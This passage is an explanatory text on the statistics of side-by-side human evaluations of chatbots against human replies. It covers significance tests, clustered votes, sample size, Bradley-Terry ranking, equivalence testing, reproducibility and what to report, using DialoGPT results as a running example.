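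Counting each neutral vote as half a win for each side gives the chatbot a win rate of (2,871 + 261) / 6,000 = 52.2%. Dropping the neutral votes gives 2,871 / 5,478 = 52.4%. The choice hardly matters here because so few votes were neutral.

The simplest check is the sign test, which drops the ties and treats each remaining vote as a fair coin toss. On average, 5,478 tosses give 2,739 heads, with a standard deviation of √5,478 / 2 = 37. The chatbot got 132 votes more than that average, which puts it z = 132 / 37 = 3.6 standard deviations above an even split. If raters had no preference, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for calling a result significant, and a z at least as far from zero as 3.6 would be much rarer.

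### Votes that come in groups

The sign test assumes that the votes are independent, but these 6,000 votes come from 2,000 contexts with three votes each. If a human comment relies on a meme that few judges know, all three judges may well vote against it, and the test would then count that one comment as three independent pieces of evidence.

A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per context and ρ is the correlation between them. With three votes per context and a ρ of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. Dividing z by √1.6 lowers it from 3.6 to 2.8. The 0.3 is an assumption, because the published totals don't show which votes were on the same context. It is plausible because Lee and colleagues found chance-corrected agreement, which is roughly the same quantity, of 0.1 to 0.5 in similar tests.

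| Question | Votes for chatbot / human | z if votes are independent | z if ρ = 0.3 | Chance of a result this uneven if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More relevant | 2,871 / 2,607 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.5% |
| More informative | 3,011 / 2,755 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.8% |
| More likely human | 2,978 / 2,781 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4% |

The lead on relevance would be significant even if the three judges always agreed, because z would still be about 2.1. The lead on humanness stops being significant if ρ is 0.4, or if the evaluator corrects for having asked three questions. Each additional question makes it more likely that at least one win is due to chance, and a common correction is to divide the 5% threshold by three.

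Zhang and colleagues tested their results by resampling, also called the bootstrap. The standard error they report for the relevance lead, 1.23 points, is what 6,000 independent votes would give, so they probably resampled single votes. Resampling by context keeps the votes together:

1. Draw 2,000 contexts at random from the original 2,000, allowing repeats, and keep all three votes on each.
2. Calculate the chatbot's lead.
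3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the leads is the confidence interval.

Zhang and colleagues put the chatbot's lead on relevance at 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 6.8. If ρ is 0.3, resampling by context would widen the interval to about 1.3 to 7.5.

Votes are also grouped by rater, because each rater judges many items. Suppose 60 raters cast 100 votes each, and some like the chatbot's style slightly more than others do, so that votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.02. This adds 99 × 0.02, or about 2.0, to the variance factor, raising it to 3.6. The z for relevance then falls to 1.9, just short of significance. A very small correlation within raters can matter more than a large one within contexts, because each rater contributes so many votes.

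Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring raters' identities. They resampled real safety ratings of chatbot conversations to compare two simulated models, one deliberately made worse. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the models were equal) was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each item and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across all items. For comments that people had rated in batches, some comparisons needed five times as many ratings to reach significance when the resampling accounted for the batches.

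An evaluator can also put both kinds of grouping into a model:

logit P(chatbot wins) = β + (effect of this context) + (effect of this rater)

Here β is the chatbot's typical lead, and the other two terms allow that lead to vary by context and by rater. The model estimates the size of this variation and widens the uncertainty about β to match. Such terms can also reveal a signal that is hidden in simpler analyses. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), dialogue ratings looked like almost pure noise on most questions until the analysis accounted for differences between raters.

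No formula can make up for having very few raters. If three people cast all the votes, the result is mostly about those three.

### How many votes are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. At the 5% significance level, the number of independent votes needed, leaving out ties, is roughly

n = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

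where p is the true win rate. (The 1.96 here is 2.8² / 4, and matches the significance threshold only by coincidence.) Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes.

| True win rate | Independent votes | Votes needed with three per context and ρ = 0.3 | Contexts for those votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% | About 3,400 | About 5,400 | About 1,800 |
| 55% | 784 | About 1,250 | About 420 |
| 60% | 196 | About 310 | About 105 |

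The DialoGPT study was therefore about the right size for the lead it found. A test like the ChatEval example, with 600 votes on 200 prompts, would have about a 50% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and about a 15% chance of detecting one of 52.4%. If contexts are easy to collect, one vote on each of 784 contexts is more efficient than three votes on each of 420, though the evaluator then can't measure how much raters disagree.

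Small tests also exaggerate the differences they do find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two chatbots, one of which 65% of people prefer. A test with 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 people detects it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, the better chatbot needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, for a significant win, so every such win overstates the true 65%.

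Card and colleagues also reviewed 117 rating-scale comparisons from papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of the experiments, raters judged 100 items or fewer, and the most common design used three ratings per item. In simulations based on typical variation between raters and items, three raters and 100 items were too few unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the whole scale.

Practice has not improved much. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer generated texts. None used a power calculation to choose its sample size, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence. The median study used 170 samples and three raters.

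People's inconsistency raises the number of votes needed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%). If each person votes for the answer they really prefer with a fixed probability, 68% consistency implies a probability of about 80%. A true preference of 60 to 40 would then appear as 56 to 44, and detecting it would take about 540 votes instead of 196. These are rough figures from a small group, but they show why a formula based on people's true preferences can underestimate the votes needed.

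The evaluator should fix the number of votes before she starts. Liu and colleagues did so in their Amazon study and criticised an earlier comparison of evaluation methods for collecting conversations until the results were significant. Suppose two systems are equally good and an evaluator checks the result after every 100 votes, stopping at the first significant difference. By 1,000 votes, she will have declared a false winner about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

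### Ranking several systems and the human together

With ten chatbots and one set of human replies, there are 55 possible pairs. The Bradley-Terry model turns the votes on them into one strength per contestant. In the form given by Agresti (1992), the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), or equivalently log(P / (1 − P)) = λᵢ − λⱼ

where π is a contestant's strength and λ is its logarithm. The second version is the formula for display order without the order term, and Elo ratings use the same relationship on a different scale. Only differences in λ matter, so an evaluator can set the human replies to 0 and read every other number as a lead over them.

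Suppose chatbot X has a λ of 0.4 and chatbot Y has a λ of −0.3. X should beat the human replies 60% of the time, and the human replies should beat Y 57% of the time. Their λs differ by 0.7, so X should beat Y 67% of the time, even if no rater has compared them. The evaluator can therefore leave some pairs out, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the contestants.

The basic model has no place for ties. Davidson's 1970 extension, which *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) names as a standard way to handle them, adds a third outcome:

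P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

The chance that i wins has the same denominator, with πᵢ as the numerator. ν sets how common ties are. In the DialoGPT votes on relevance, ν is 522 / √(2,871 × 2,607) = 0.19, so equally strong contestants would tie 8.7% of the time. If one were 20 times as strong as the other, they would tie about 4% of the time.

In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added display order to the Bradley-Terry model by multiplying the strength of the second reply by a factor γ. If γ is 1, order has no effect. The 53-to-47 lean towards the second reply in HelpSteer2-Preference would correspond to a γ of about 1.13. The model can include style terms in a similar way. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes software that can fit order effects and random effects, such as differences between raters.

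### When no ranking fits

A single ranking requires that if Ben's reply beats Chatbot 2's, and Chatbot 2's beats Chatbot 1's, then Ben's also beats Chatbot 1's. Votes may not follow this pattern. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank the basil replies as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | Chatbot 2 | Chatbot 1 |
| 2 | Chatbot 1 | Ben | Chatbot 2 |
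| 3 | Chatbot 2 | Chatbot 1 | Ben |

Ben beats Chatbot 2, Chatbot 2 beats Chatbot 1, and Chatbot 1 beats Ben, each by two groups of raters to one. Every rater ranks the three consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same strength and predict a 50-50 split for every pair, although each pair actually splits 67 to 33.

Lee and colleagues found such a cycle. On one set of prompts, Blender beat DialoGPT, and DialoGPT beat ConvAI2, a simple chatbot that came second to last overall. Yet ConvAI2 beat Blender by 2 points. The researchers found 54 votes for replies they considered clearly worse, all from the same seven raters, who agreed with other raters less often than chance would predict. The cycle therefore probably came from careless voting rather than taste. But removing raters only from comparisons with surprising results makes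 the ranking look more consistent than the votes were, so evaluators should apply the same removal rule to every pair.

The researcher should also publish the result of each pair beside the ranking. If the claim is that a chatbot beats people, the first result to check is its direct comparison with the human replies, because the chatbot can rank higher and still lose that comparison when the results form a cycle.

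### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

The plain version of DialoGPT got 2,671 votes for relevance and the human comments got 2,816. The chatbot was 2.4 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.85 points behind to 0.02 ahead, and a p-value of 0.055. Zhang and colleagues describe the plain version's differences from the human comments as not statistically significant. That is true for relevance, but in their results the human comments were significantly ahead on the other two questions.

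Even for relevance, the interval is compatible with a deficit of nearly 5 points, so the test's failure to show a difference does not mean that there is none. Small tests can easily miss a real difference. If a chatbot lost to people by 29 votes to 21, the difference would not be significant, but its true win rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 56%.

To support a claim of equality, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference she would consider too small to matter. She then tests two hypotheses, that the chatbot is behind by at least that much and that it is ahead by at least that much. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she can conclude that the two are equal to within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

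Suppose she chose a margin of 5 points for the plain version. If the votes were independent, the 90% interval would run from 4.5 points behind to 0.4 behind, which is inside the margin. With the assumed correlation of 0.3, it would run from about 5.0 behind to 0.2 ahead, so its lower end would be almost exactly on the margin. With a margin of 4 points, the claim would fail with or without the correlation. She has to fix the margin before seeing the votes because afterwards she could pick one that gives the answer she wants.

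A chatbot can also be statistically significantly better than people and still equal to them within a margin set in advance. With a margin of 10 points, this would be true of the re-ranked version on relevance, because raters preferred its replies by less than that.

Showing that chatbot and human replies are equally good takes many votes. Even if they are, an evaluator needs about 860 independent votes to have an 80% chance of showing that the win rate is between 45% and 55%, and about 5,400 to show that it is between 48% and 52%. It is easier to show only that the chatbot is no worse than people, because only the lower limit matters.

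### Do the results hold when others repeat the test?

A confidence interval describes how the result might vary if other votes were collected in the same way. It doesn't account for a second laboratory recruiting different people and interpreting unclear instructions differently. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) bring together repeats of 26 published human evaluations. Each evaluation measured a single criterion, and together they covered many kinds of generated text, not just chat.

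Some studies held up very well when repeated. In one, raters chose which of two reworded sentences was closer in meaning to the original sentence. Two laboratories repeated it with 120 raters each, and both found the same winner as the original study for all six pairs of systems. Results were less consistent for a study in which raters chose the better of two summaries. One repeat agreed with the original study about which system was better, and the other found the opposite. Each version of that study had only four raters.

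Fact checking could be even less stable. In one original study, two raters both found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the scientific definitions written by three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system that had looked by far the most accurate now looked slightly worse than the other two. Language models given the same task agreed with the original raters.

Across all the repeats, judgments that compared systems with each other varied less than separate ratings did. The averages were 16 and 23, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and anything above about 30 is poor. Studies with more raters and only two or three possible answers also tended to repeat better. These features often occurred together, along with simpler questions, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from comparing systems directly.

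Direct comparisons can also fail to replicate. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser tried and failed to reproduce the result of a study comparing how fluent several systems' texts were. Their raters were more inclined to prefer one of the responses. The researchers had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants or individual votes.

*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that other researchers could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations using public information alone. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) reports that the project behind many of the repeat evaluations had to rethink its whole design because of the problems listed in its title.

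### What to publish

Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 details that help others repeat a human evaluation. At least half of the papers gave 7 or fewer, and none gave all 20, even though any mention of a detail counted. Nearly all named the criterion, but only about half described the instructions to raters. A report on a comparison with human replies should state at least the following.

| Part of the test | What to state |
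|---|---|
| Human replies | Who wrote them, for whom, what the writers knew, and how the evaluator selected them |
| Chatbot replies | Exact model version, instructions and settings, and how many attempts it had |
| Contexts | Their source and number, how the evaluator chose them, and how many turns raters saw |
| Question and screen | Full wording, every possible answer, display order, labels and any editing of the replies |
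| Raters | Number, recruitment, relevant knowledge, training, pay and votes per person |
| Screening | The rule, how many people it removed, and the result with and without them |
| Plan | Sample size and the reason for it, when collection would stop, and any margin for equality |
| Votes | Wins, losses and ties for every pair, separately for each display order |
| Analysis | The treatment of ties, the test, and how it allowed for repeated contexts and raters |
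| Accuracy | Who checked the facts, with what sources, and the errors found on both sides |

Card and colleagues also recommend sharing the anonymised raw data and the analysis code. For a side-by-side test, that means a file with one row per vote, giving the context, an anonymous code for the rater, the two replies, their order and the rater's answer. With such a file for DialoGPT, anyone could calculate the correlation between votes on the same context instead of assuming it is 0.3.
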